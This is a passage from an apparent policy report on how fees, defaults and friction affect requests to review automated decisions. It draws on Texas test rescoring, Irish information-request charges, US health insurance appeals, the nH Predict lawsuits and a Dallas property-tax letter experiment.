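### Why 34% is not the engine's error rate

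As a state official rightly told Alpine's superintendent, districts pick the tests they send for rescoring. If teachers read the essays and choose those that look under-scored, a high success rate shows that the teachers choose well, not that a third of all scores are too low. The state prefers to cite the share of written answers on the reading tests that changed, which was under 0.5%. That figure understates the errors because it counts every answer that nobody rescored as correctly scored.

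Because scores can only go up, some would rise by luck. If two competent markers disagreed on 30% of essays, and the second was more generous in half of those cases, rescoring a random batch would raise 15% of the scores, even if the engine were as good as any human. The 30% is invented, but the result is close to the one in six that the additional requests achieved in 2026. Districts may therefore be paying partly for a second draw from a noisy process and keeping the better result. A Texas court reasoned similarly in July 2025 when it ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. In its view, a changed score shows that the engine and a person disagreed, but not which was right.

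The 2026 corrections also don't show whether the engine or people score more accurately. The engine had given 58% of the scores that the state raised, and people had given the other 42%, although people score only about a quarter of answers. Human scores were therefore raised at a higher rate, but the answers that people score include the borderline and unusual ones, on which a second marker is more likely to disagree.

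Dallas's third-grade results are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement between markers. Of roughly 450 tests, 85% went up, and in nearly 40% of cases the gain was at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts sent also went up. Gains this large and frequent mean that something probably went wrong with the scoring of that grade. The state told The Austin Chronicle that if an engine doesn't match human scoring well enough, it pauses the scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected answers. Here the pattern came to light because districts had put up $50 a test. A third-grader with the same problem in a district that sent nothing would have kept the low score unless the state rechecked it on its own initiative.

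The state does recheck some answers without a request. In its 2026 annual review, it rechecked more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on about 1.7% of them, or 27,200 pupils' scores, The Texas Tribune reported. The automated engine had scored none of the changed answers, so the 1.7% is not its error rate and can't be compared with Dallas's 34%. Those answers were brief typed entries, such as a number, word or phrase, for which the original rules were too strict. An agency spokesman gave the example of a pupil who typed "ferst" for "first".

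So the review can't show how often the engine is wrong about essays, but it does show how much a decision-maker can correct without waiting for requests. The review charged no fee and helped about twice as many pupils as the 64,489 requests did, including pupils in places where nobody had thought to ask. The work was also easier because an expert who decides to accept "ferst" can apply that decision to every pupil who typed it, while each essay has to be read individually.

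### Experiments that changed the price

Because Texas kept its fee at $50, its figures can't show how many more people would request a review if it were free. Economists have varied prices at random, often for health products in poor countries, to study how small charges affect demand.

In *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007), Kremer and Miguel studied a programme that gave schoolchildren in western Kenya drugs against intestinal worms. The drugs had been free, but in 2001 the programme randomly chose 25 of 50 schools to charge parents an average of about 30 US cents per child. About 75% of pupils took the drugs in the schools that stayed free, compared with about 19% in the schools that charged. Families paid one fee however many children they had, so the price per child varied. Uptake hardly varied with that price, which suggests that charging anything at all mattered more than the amount.

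*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) reports a similar experiment with antimalarial bed nets. Kenyan antenatal clinics were randomly assigned to give the nets away or sell them at one of several low prices. At 60 cents, still a 90% subsidy, uptake was 60 percentage points lower than when the nets were free.

In both experiments, the prices cut demand sharply without directing the products to the people who needed them most. Kenyan children with heavier worm infections were no more likely than other children to get the drugs when their parents had to pay. Anaemia is a common sign of malaria, but women who paid more for nets were no more anaemic than the average woman at the clinics. They were also no more likely to use the nets than women who got them free.

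*Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2010) reports better screening in an experiment in Zambia with a chlorine solution for purifying water. Households that were willing to pay more were more likely to put it in their drinking water. The difference may lie in what people knew, since a price can select people only on what they know about themselves. A household can predict whether it will treat its water, but a parent can't easily see how badly a child is infected.

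The same limit applies to review. Texas teachers can compare an essay with the scoring guide, but a loan applicant refused by a credit model without explanation is more like the Kenyan parent. Fewer applicants would ask for review if there were a fee, but there is little reason to expect those who still asked to be the ones whose refusals were wrong.

A fee for review would probably reduce requests too, but the three-quarters drop in the Kenyan schools is a poor guide to how much. Thirty cents meant more to a rural Kenyan family in 2001 than it would to most insurance customers. The parents and the pregnant women could not get their money back, whereas a refundable fee is returned to those who win. People may also be keener to undo a decision that has just hurt them than to prevent an illness that may never come. The free drugs and nets took almost no effort to get, because the children were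 already at school and the women at the clinic. Even a free review involves a form and some waiting, so uptake before any fee may be 2% instead of 75%. The few who complete the form are unusually determined, and a small charge might put off a smaller proportion of them.

### Ireland's charges for information requests

Ireland introduced a fee for a public service that had been mostly free, and later removed part of the fee. Its freedom of information law lets anyone ask a public body for records. Officials, not software, decide these requests. Someone who is refused can ask for an internal review, in which a more senior official decides afresh, and can then appeal to the independent Information Commissioner. From July 2003, people who wanted anything other than their own personal records had to pay €15 for the request, €75 for the internal review and €150 for the appeal, with lower rates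 for some people on low incomes.

Public bodies received about 18,400 requests in 2003 and about 12,600 in 2004, a fall of nearly a third. That understates the change, because the fee did not apply in the first half of 2003. The Information Commissioner's 2004 review found that overall use of the law had fallen by more than half, and requests for non-personal records by about three-quarters. Requests for personal records, which stayed free, fell much less. The overall fall is steep, like the one after UK employment tribunals began to charge in 2013, but the fee may not explain all of it, because the law that introduced the charges also made it easier for the government to withhold some papers.

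The charges rose at each stage. Disputing a refusal cost five times as much as making the request, and anyone who went all the way to the Commissioner paid €240 in total. A journalist who expected a refusal had to budget at least €90 to get a second opinion. Some people may therefore have decided against making the €15 request because of the €75 charge that was likely to follow.

In October 2014 Ireland abolished the €15 charge for requests and cut the charges for challenging a decision to €30 and €50. Public bodies received about 28,000 requests in 2015, over a third more than the year before, although the new law also covered more bodies. These totals show how people responded to a fee for making a request, but not how many people who were refused went without a review because of the €75 fee, which is the closer parallel to Dana's $25.

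### The fee inside a discount

Many traffic and parking penalties come with a discount for prompt payment, which people can lose by contesting the penalty. In Spain, a driver who pays within 20 days gets half off and gives up the right to dispute the fine with the authority. In France, a driver who contests a speed camera fine must usually first deposit the full fixed amount, which is €135 for many offences, compared with €90 for prompt payment. English councils generally halve a parking penalty if the driver pays within 14 days. If they reject an informal challenge received in that time, they usually offer the discount again, but a driver who takes the case to the independent tribunal and loses pays in full. Officers often check a camera's evidence before a notice goes out, so these decisions are not always automated in the strict sense, but the incentive to pay rather than contest is the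 same.

Suppose a bus lane camera misreads another car's number plate as Dana's. She gets a penalty of $100, or $50 if she pays within two weeks. Contesting it would take effort she values at $10, and she thinks she has a 40% chance of winning.

| If Dana contests and loses | Cost of paying at once | Expected cost of contesting | Does she contest? | Contests if her chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
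| She pays $100, and there was never a discount | $100 | $70 | Yes | 10% |
| She pays $100, because she has lost the discount | $50 | $70 | No | 60% |
| She pays $75, a partial discount | $50 | $55 | No | 47% |
| She pays $50, because the discount waits for the answer | $50 | $40 | Yes | 20% |

Losing the discount has the same effect as a refundable $50 fee for disputing a $50 penalty. The third row resembles a 25% discount for drivers who lose at the parking tribunal, which the UK government said in 2014 it would try. That tribunal discount would help some drivers but not Dana. Keeping the original discount available until the authority answers removes the hidden fee.

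A hidden fee of this kind also grows with the penalty. A flat $25 charge matters less as the fine rises, but a driver who gives up the same half-price offer to contest a $1,000 fine risks paying $500 more. Whatever the size of the fine, a driver who would forfeit a 50% discount needs a better than even chance of winning to make contesting worthwhile.

Well under 1% of the parking and traffic penalties that councils issue in England and Wales reach the independent tribunals, and drivers win a large share of those cases. This could be because the prospect of losing the early-payment discount deters all but the most confident drivers. It could also be because most penalised drivers had in fact parked illegally, councils had already cancelled many of the bad penalties, or people found the paperwork too much trouble. To separate these explanations, a council would have to hold the discount open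 for some drivers and not for others, and compare how many in each group appealed.

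## Defaults: review that happens unless refused, and review that must be requested

Suppose Dana reads her renewal notice and means to respond, but never does. Whether anyone checks her surcharge then depends on the default. If the insurer offers review only on request, nobody checks it and she pays the extra $100. If it offers review unless declined, a member of staff checks it within a month, because she didn't tick the box refusing a check. Under automatic referral, a rule decides whether staff check the surcharge, whatever she does. A rule that refers only surcharges above $500 would leave hers unchecked.

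Reviewing every decision unless the customer declines spares people the effort of asking, but it also removes most of the screening that effort provided. Dana gets a review, but so does the customer who was surcharged correctly and has only a 5% chance of winning. In the earlier example of 100,000 surcharges, 5,000 of them wrong, reviewers looked at 150 cases on request and corrected 60. If 90% of customers don't tick the box to decline and the reviewers are as good as before, they look at 90,000 cases and correct 2,700. The insurer corrects 45 times as many errors but does 600 times as many reviews, and the overturn rate falls from 40% to 3%.

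Charging customers a fee works badly when review happens unless they refuse it. If the insurer signed everyone up for a $25 review unless they declined, then on average Dana would gain $15 by doing nothing, but the customer with a 5% chance of success would lose $20. Most surcharges are correct, so most of the money would come from people who had little to gain and hadn't noticed they could decline. In practice, someone other than the customer has to pay for this kind of review.

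### Why people do nothing

Asking for a review takes effort, and people easily put it off, as Dana's plan to do it tomorrow showed. Even a small effort can be enough to stop people from acting. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) estimates that a one-off cost of a few hundred dollars is enough to explain why workers stay with a pension default, partly because those who start saving late can catch up. Someone who misses the deadline for a review can't catch up, so delay may harm them more than it harms the worker.

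People may also read a default as advice. If the insurer checks surcharges only when customers complain, Dana may infer that the software is usually right. Other customers never notice that they can ask for a check, because the offer is on page four. A shorter form reduces the effort and a reminder helps people who forgot, but neither does much for a customer who thinks her case is weak because the insurer didn't check it.

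### How strong defaults are

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that in 1998 stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its retirement savings plan and began enrolling them unless they declined. Among people with a similar length of service, participation rose from 37% to 86%. About three in five of the participants hired under the new rule kept both the default savings rate and the default fund, a combination that almost nobody had chosen before. The company didn't assign employees to the two rules at random, but it is hard to think what else could have caused such a large rise.

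*Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) reports an online experiment that asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed in, and when they had to choose with no default, 79% agreed. Most people who do nothing under an opt-in rule may therefore have no objection to donating. Requiring a choice would also work for Dana's insurer, which could refuse to complete a renewal until the customer had answered yes or no to a free check. That would deal with inattention and delay, and the insurer wouldn't have to review the surcharges of people who said no.

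The same article shows that a default can affect consent much more than it affects donations. In the European countries it compares, between 4% and 28% of people had consented under opt-in rules, against 86% to nearly 100% under opt-out rules. But it estimates that an opt-out rule raised donations only from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Hospitals still have to identify donors, and doctors usually consult the family. *Opt-Out Defaults Do Not Increase Organ Donation Rates* (Dallacker et al., 2024) followed five countries that switched to opt-out and found no increase in donation from deceased donors.

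Pension researchers have made a similar correction. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened after enrolment in nine American retirement plans. Many employees left their jobs, often before they had earned the right to keep all the employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income. A second default, which raised contributions every year, added 0.3%, and only 40% of the employees subject to it accepted the first increase.

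Researchers disagree about the average effect across all kinds of default. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. The effect varied widely and was larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. On the usual statistical assumptions, an effect of that size would raise uptake from 50% to about 75%, or from 3% to about 11%.

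In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 400 results on nudges of all kinds and estimated an effect size of 0.62 for defaults. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so published studies may overstate the effect. In *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data to correct for this and estimated an average effect of 0.04 for all nudges. For the group that includes defaults, they estimated 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and judged the evidence inconclusive. An effect of 0.12 would raise uptake from 3% to only about 4%.

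Neither average helps much in predicting what a particular default will do. Although publication bias can inflate an average, it can't explain a 49-point rise in one company's records. It is a bigger concern for small experiments, and for the assumption that a default that works for pensions will work as well for something else.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided the problem by including every trial that two American nudge units had run, published or unpublished. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Nearly all of these nudges were letters, emails and similar messages, so the result is better evidence about reminders than about defaults. If a reminder raised uptake by 1.4 points among the 5,000 customers whom Dana's insurer had wrongly surcharged, 70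 more of them would ask for review. If reviewers corrected 60% of errors, 42 more would get their money back.

### Outside review of refused health care

American health insurance has both kinds of default for what looks like the same decision. If an insurer upholds its refusal on a first appeal, patients with plans bought on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance, have to request the independent review described earlier. Independent review is automatic for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare's public cover mainly to people over 65. The published figures don't separate refusals made by software from those made by staff, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about automated decisions.

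A Medicare Advantage plan that upholds its refusal on appeal, even in part, must send the case file to the independent reviewer, according to *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The reviewer then has 30 days to decide most requests for treatment, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. HHS, the health department, adds that a plan must also forward the case if it misses its own deadline for answering the appeal.

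Only the middle step, forwarding the case to the reviewer, is automatic. The patient, or a doctor on the patient's behalf, must make the first appeal, which happened for 11.5% of refusals according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research organisation. If the plan dismisses an appeal without deciding it, the patient must ask the reviewer in writing to examine the dismissal. A patient who loses before the reviewer can request a hearing within 60 days, but only if at least $200 is at stake. The forwarding also depends on the company that made the refusal. The hospital trade group FAH (2024) complains in a letter that plans have failed to pass on cases brought by hospitals outside their networks.

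Few patients with HealthCare.gov plans request outside review after their insurer upholds a refusal. Lo, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, count at least 5,000 requests in 2023, or 3% of the refusals that insurers had upheld on appeal. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports at least 5,881 in 2024, or 4%. Price can't explain much of this, because review is free or costs at most a refundable $25.

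By contrast, the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments* reports that Medicare's reviewer received 165,000 cases in 2022 and decided only 3.0% of them in the patient's favour, down from 7.1% in 2016. The rate was highest for emergency room visits (6.3%) and lowest for medical equipment (1.7%).

Patients who request outside review do far better. The government hides small numbers in the HealthCare.gov data, so nobody can calculate an overturn rate from it, but some states publish their own. *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*, in Becker's, describes a study of 51,236 cases in California, New York, Washington and Oregon, in which reviewers reversed 46% of refusals. Healthcare Dive reported that the rate in New York rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025.

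The gap between 3% and 46% is close to the one at Dana's insurer, where the overturn rate was 3% when nearly every case went to a reviewer and 40% when customers had to ask. Screening alone could produce this gap, since a system that reviews everything also reviews the hopeless cases. The higher overturn rate therefore doesn't show that patients are better off where they must ask.

The table below follows 1,000 refusals that patients have already appealed once. The first row comes from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers large insurers' 2025 refusals to approve treatment in advance. The other rows use the rates given above, but those rates come from other years and partly from other kinds of refusal.

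| Of 1,000 appealed refusals | Medicare Advantage | HealthCare.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer reverses its own decision | 670 | 430 |
| Insurer upholds it | 330 | 570 |
| Case reaches an outside reviewer | 330 | 23 |
| Outside reviewer reverses it | 10 | 10 |

On these figures, outside reviewers help about the same number of patients in both systems, but Medicare's reviewers conduct 14 times as many reviews to do so. The main difference is in the first row, where Medicare Advantage insurers reverse 240 more of their own refusals. If the prospect of automatic outside review accounts for even a tenth of that gap, it helps more patients than the outside reviewers do.

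### Does automatic forwarding make insurers more careful?

The health department's inspector general has suggested that a plan has a reason to examine the first appeal more carefully if it knows an outsider will see every refusal it upholds. Medicare also includes the reviewer's reversals in plans' star ratings. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that a plan may therefore prefer to reverse a refusal rather than risk losing before the reviewer. Shavell expected the threat of appeal to affect adjudicators in the same way.

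Figures for individual insurers give the idea some support. In 2025, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage but only 54% on HealthCare.gov, where the rule is different. But UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, which has no automatic outside review. Within Medicare Advantage, plans reversed 95% of appealed refusals of nursing-facility care but only 36% for long-term care hospitals, although the forwarding rule is the same for both. The type of care evidently has a large effect on reversal rates and could explain some of Centene's gap.

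Medicaid is in some ways a closer comparison than HealthCare.gov, because most of its patients are also in private plans that the government pays for. KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs* reports that only 2% of the refusals these plans upheld in 2019 went to a state hearing. External medical review was also rare, at 5%, according to Healthcare Dive, and the inspector general recommended making it automatic. Medicaid patients pay little or nothing for their care and often cannot afford refused treatment themselves, so it seems unlikely that so few went further because they had little to gain.

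### What else differs between the two groups

The 3% on HealthCare.gov probably makes patients look more reluctant than they are. It is a share of all upheld refusals, but only some types qualify for outside review, mainly those that depend on medical judgement. Lack of medical necessity made up just 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusals in 2024. If a fifth of the upheld refusals qualified (a guess, since nobody publishes the number), uptake among patients who could ask would be 15% to 20%. Indiana's rate was similar in 2025, when insurers upheld 916 refusals on appeal and patients filed 163 external appeals, or 18%, according to the State of Indiana's *Grievance and Appeal Statistics*. The rate was 28% in 2024, so most patients didn't ask in either year.

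The disputes also differ, because the HealthCare.gov data on outside review cover bills for treatment patients have already had, while many Medicare Advantage appeals concern treatment patients are still waiting for. A patient who needs a hospital bed this week has more reason to appeal than one disputing a bill for a blood test. Medicare's reviewer also hears payment disputes, which may make up most of its work. Data from MedPAC (2025), which advises Congress on Medicare, imply that plans upheld about 58,000 refusals of advance approval on first appeal in 2022, far fewer than the 165,000 cases that reached the reviewer.

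Medicare patients are also more likely to know that they can appeal a refusal to an outside body. In a 2023 KFF survey, 58% of them knew this, compared with 34% of people with marketplace plans. Some of that difference may come from the default, since patients whose plan forwards the case learn that the reviewer exists.

Forwarding changes the default and also removes paperwork, because the plan assembles and sends the file. The patient doesn't have to fill out a form, meet a deadline or pay postage. A marketplace insurer that kept review on request but offered it through a single button might get much of the same increase. The published figures don't separate the default's effect on the gap from that of the paperwork.

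A comparison within Medicare would be a better test. In Part D, Medicare's prescription drug cover, a patient whose plan upholds a refusal normally has to request independent review. CMS's *Redetermination by the Part D Plan Sponsor* describes one exception, in which the plan must forward the case automatically if it has upheld a decision that the patient is at risk under a drug management programme. Part D and Medicare Advantage cover much the same patients, often through the same insurer, so comparing how many upheld refusals reach the reviewer in each would remove several of the differences above.

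Part D also shows that overturn rates can be low without automatic forwarding. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals*, a study of refusals to pay for GLP-1 drugs (used for diabetes and weight loss), found that independent reviewers rarely reversed these refusals between 2020 and 2025, even though someone had to request each review. By 2025 the main ground for refusal was that doctors had prescribed the drugs for uses that Medicare didn't cover. Reviewers can do little about such refusals, whether the cases are forwarded automatically or someone requests the review.

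### Why an appeal is unlike a pension

An employer that enrols its staff in a pension plan usually wants them to stay in it. Dana's insurer has a reason to want customers to decline review, because it loses $100 each time a reviewer finds in a customer's favour, and it also writes the notice that explains the default. American banks had a similar incentive with overdraft fees. Since 2010 they have needed a customer's consent before charging these fees on cash machine withdrawals and most debit card payments, so a customer who does nothing is protected. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks campaigned for consent and got it from many of the customers who overdrew most often, the people the rule was meant to help. If an insurer had to provide review unless the customer declined it, the insurer could similarly promise to confirm the renewal at once for anyone who waived the check.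 Automatic referral is harder to undermine this way because the customer has nothing to waive.

Enrolment also needs nothing further once it has happened, whereas a person still has to win a review, which often takes evidence. If the insurer's staff checked Dana's surcharge by default, they would find an accident in her file and confirm the surcharge, because her previous insurer still has the letter showing that the accident was another driver's. Some forwarded Medicare cases may have the same problem, since a plan that forwards its own file may send the reviewer little that it hasn't already rejected. In New York, where patients have to request outside review, they, their doctors and other caregivers often write several letters in support, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*.

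Automatic review therefore helps most those people whose evidence is already in the file. Texas can rescore borderline essays without hearing from the pupils because each essay contains everything a second marker needs. In Dana's case, the reviewer would have to ask her something, such as whether she recognises the accident on her record, and she would still have to answer.

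## Friction: why free review is seldom requested

If Dana's insurer dropped the $25 fee and changed nothing else, several things could still keep her from getting a review:

- She may not learn of the decision. The notice gives a new premium, and she could take the extra $100 for an ordinary price rise.
- She may not know that she can challenge it.
- She may not understand the reason. A phrase like "updated risk profile" wouldn't tell her that the software had counted another driver's accident.
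- She may not manage to get the letter from her old insurer.
- She may miss the deadline.
- She may not want to wait a month for an answer.
- She may fear reprisal, for instance that whoever opens her file will find a reason to charge her more.

If each of these seven obstacles stopped half the people who reached it, 0.8% of people in her position would get past them all. Removing one obstacle would raise that to only 1.6%, and removing three to about 6%. Real obstacles differ in size, and people who get past the early ones are probably more determined than average. But uptake can be tiny even when no single step looks hard, and an insurer that fixes one step may see little improvement.

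Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use "administrative burden" to mean what people must learn, do and endure to get something from the state (*Administrative Burden*, 2018). Cass Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean friction, from public bodies or companies, that keeps people from getting what they want (*Sludge*, 2021).

### Refused bills and refused treatments

In American health insurance, the first appeal goes to the insurer and is free, so the figures give some idea of how friction affects appeals when there is no fee. In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov refused about 85 million claims from hospitals and doctors in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those refusals, or about three in every thousand, according to KFF. The insurers upheld 66% of the refusals they reconsidered. (The published totals give 63%, probably because they leave out small counts.) In 2023 they upheld 56%,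 according to KFF's *HealthCare.gov Insurers Denied Nearly 1 in 5 In-Network Claims in 2023* (2025).

Those claims were bills for past treatment. The table compares them with requests to approve treatment in advance (prior authorization), using KFF's 2025 figures for non-urgent requests to the largest insurers and its 2024 figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers.

| What the insurer decided | Share refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
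|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, network bills, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% |
| HealthCare.gov, advance approval, 2025 | 18% | Not published | 43% |
| Medicaid managed care, advance approval, 2025 | 14% | Not published | 47% |
| Medicare Advantage, advance approval, 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Medicare Advantage, advance approval, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 81% |

In the last two rows, the 2024 figures count every request equally, but KFF weighted the 2025 figures by membership. That weighting gives a lot of influence to UnitedHealth, which receives few requests per member and refuses an unusually large share of them. The difference between the rows therefore doesn't show that Medicare Advantage insurers became harsher in 2025.

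### Why so few appeal, and why the rates differ

The figure of three in a thousand makes patients look more passive than they are. A quarter of the reasons that HealthCare.gov insurers gave for refusing in-network bills were administrative, such as duplicate bills, missing information or late filing. If a hospital sends the same bill twice and the insurer refuses the second copy, the patient loses nothing. When a hospital corrects a mistake by filing a new claim, the original still counts as refused, even after the insurer pays the new one.

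Nobody publishes the share of refusals that leave a patient with a bill worth disputing. If it were one in ten, uptake among those patients would be about 3%. In a 2023 KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal, which suggests somewhat higher uptake, though not all of those problems were refusals.

Some of the obstacles on Dana's list appear in the same data. Only 40% of people in the survey believed they had a legal right to take a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. The most common reason for refusal that insurers reported to the government was "other", at 36%. If their letters to patients are equally vague, patients can't tell what evidence to send. Patients may also have to start again after clearing an obstacle. In an example from KFF, an insurer refuses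 a claim because the patient's name is misspelled, the hospital corrects the name, and the insurer refuses the claim again because the plan doesn't cover the service.

Appeals are far more common when the patient is still waiting for treatment, and the 11.5% appeal rate in Medicare Advantage is up from 7.5% in 2019. Patients who are still waiting have more at stake, and a doctor who has already decided to provide the treatment may file the appeal. A medical office that files appeals every week knows the forms and has the records, so it faces much less friction than a patient would.

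Differences between insurers fit this explanation. In Kaiser's plans, patients or doctors appealed 1.6% of refusals, compared with 19.9% in CVS Health's. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group. Its doctors may therefore be less inclined to appeal its refusals, or may settle disagreements with it without an appeal.

Appeal success rates depend heavily on why the insurer refused. An insurer can approve a request that lacked a scan or a doctor's note as soon as the document arrives, but better documentation won't help if the plan excludes the service. Exclusions made up 13% of the reasons for denial on HealthCare.gov. Automatic forwarding may also raise the success rate in Medicare Advantage.

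### Software and the lawsuits over it

Nobody outside the insurers knows how many of these refusals are automated. KFF describes their claims systems as proprietary and largely unknown to the public. Software presumably handles most duplicate bills, since spotting them takes no medical judgement. In 2025 the large insurers typically answered a standard request for advance approval in about a day, and KFF thinks growing use of technology is part of the reason. But a fast answer could come from a person who used software to find the relevant records. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or refuse with technology such as AI.

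Patients have gone to court, and *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the best-known case. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth let a program called nH Predict make such decisions. The program compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need.

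UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide what it covers. But according to internal documents that Potter cites, naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the program, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Even if the target applied to the average across patients, it would leave staff little room to disagree with the software.

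The court hasn't yet decided who is right. It dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs sue for breach of contract. They argue that UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, then used software instead.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works, how the company oversees it and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, but lets the company withhold the source code and underlying data. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and sets a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

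If the court allows a class action, members who never appealed could also be owed money. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) proposes to measure part of the damages by how much members overpaid for their insurance, given UnitedHealth's alleged conduct, and that amount would not depend on whether they had asked for a review.

Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. In August 2025 a judge let its members pursue claims including fraud and breach of contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists both cases alongside one that patients brought against Cigna in California in July 2023. Those patients allege that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a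 second. If they are right, these decisions were automated even though a doctor approved each one, because a doctor who spends a second on a refusal has no meaningful part in it.

### Reading an overturn rate

According to the complaint against UnitedHealth, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and about 90% of those appeals succeeded. The plaintiffs treat this as a 90% error rate, but that doesn't follow. If an insurer refused 100,000 patients, 200 of them appealed and 180 won, any of the error rates below would be possible, assuming reviewers always decide correctly.

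| Refusals that were wrong | Uptake among wronged patients | Uptake among the rest | How much likelier the wronged were to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 18% | 0.02% | About 890 times |
| 10,000 (10%) | 1.8% | 0.022% | 81 times |
| 50,000 (50%) | 0.36% | 0.04% | 9 times |
| 90,000 (90%) | 0.2% | 0.2% | Equally likely |

The general relation is

appeals won / appeals lost = (wrong refusals / correct refusals) × (uptake among the wronged / uptake among the rest)

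The overturn rate therefore equals the error rate only if wronged patients are as likely to appeal as everyone else. They are probably more likely to, because a patient who still can't climb the stairs at home has more reason to appeal than one who has recovered, and is more likely to have a doctor's support.

It is hard to believe, though, that wronged patients are 890 times more likely to appeal, when so many people don't know their rights or understand the reason given for a refusal. A ninefold difference is more plausible. So if the complaint's figures are right, they are some evidence that wrong refusals were common, but they don't show whether the error rate was 30% or 90%.

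The error rate could even be higher than the overturn rate, because the sickest patients may be the most likely to be wrongly refused and the least able to appeal. If wrongly refused patients were half as likely to appeal as other refused patients, a 90% overturn rate would imply that about 95% of refusals were wrong.

A reversal often doesn't mean the first decision was wrong, though all of this assumes it does. An insurer may have correctly refused a treatment based on the file it had, then correctly approved it once the doctor sent a missing record. It may also give in because a dispute would cost more than the treatment.

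A decision-maker could learn more by making appeals easier for a random group of people. If the additional appeals succeed about as often as the usual ones, the people deterred by friction have cases about as strong as those of the people who appeal anyway. Researchers in Texas ran such an experiment on property taxes.

### Letters to homeowners in Dallas

Dallas County taxes homes on their estimated market value. Inspecting every house would cost too much, so the appraisal office relies on statistical models. This makes the decisions close to automated, though staff may check some of them. Owners who think the estimate is too high have a month to protest, online or by mail. Protesting is free and can't raise the tax, and there is no penalty for skipping the hearing. Yet in 2020 only 8.4% of owners protested for themselves, and a similar number used an agent, who may keep up to half of the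 savings. About 70% of those who protested for themselves succeeded, and they saved an average of $485 in the first year.

Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020), in *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, sent letters to 50,394 households chosen at random from 78,462 that had not yet protested that year. The basic letter led to a website with step-by-step instructions. An extended version also had a nearly completed form, with a ticked box, a suggested value for the home and a short argument in a handwriting font. The argument cited a similar house nearby that had recently sold for less than the county's estimate of the owner's home.

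Without a letter, 8.7% of households protested. The basic letter added 1.8 percentage points and the extended letter 3.5. About 30% of the letters probably went unread, and correcting for that raises the estimated effects to 2.5 and 5.0 points. Many people seem to have used the ready-made argument unchanged. Among those who protested online, the extended letter raised the share who entered almost exactly the suggested value from about 3% to nearly 19%.

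The letters probably did more than remind people that they could protest. A reminder would have had the same effect with or without the argument, but adding the argument nearly doubled the effect. Some households had just received an official notice of their home's value, which also served as a reminder. The basic letter raised protests by 1.4 points among them and 1.9 points among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The basic letter's effect is close to the 1.4-point average that DellaVigna and Linos found across trials by American nudge units. The extended letter had a larger effect, probably because it did part of the work of protesting for the households.

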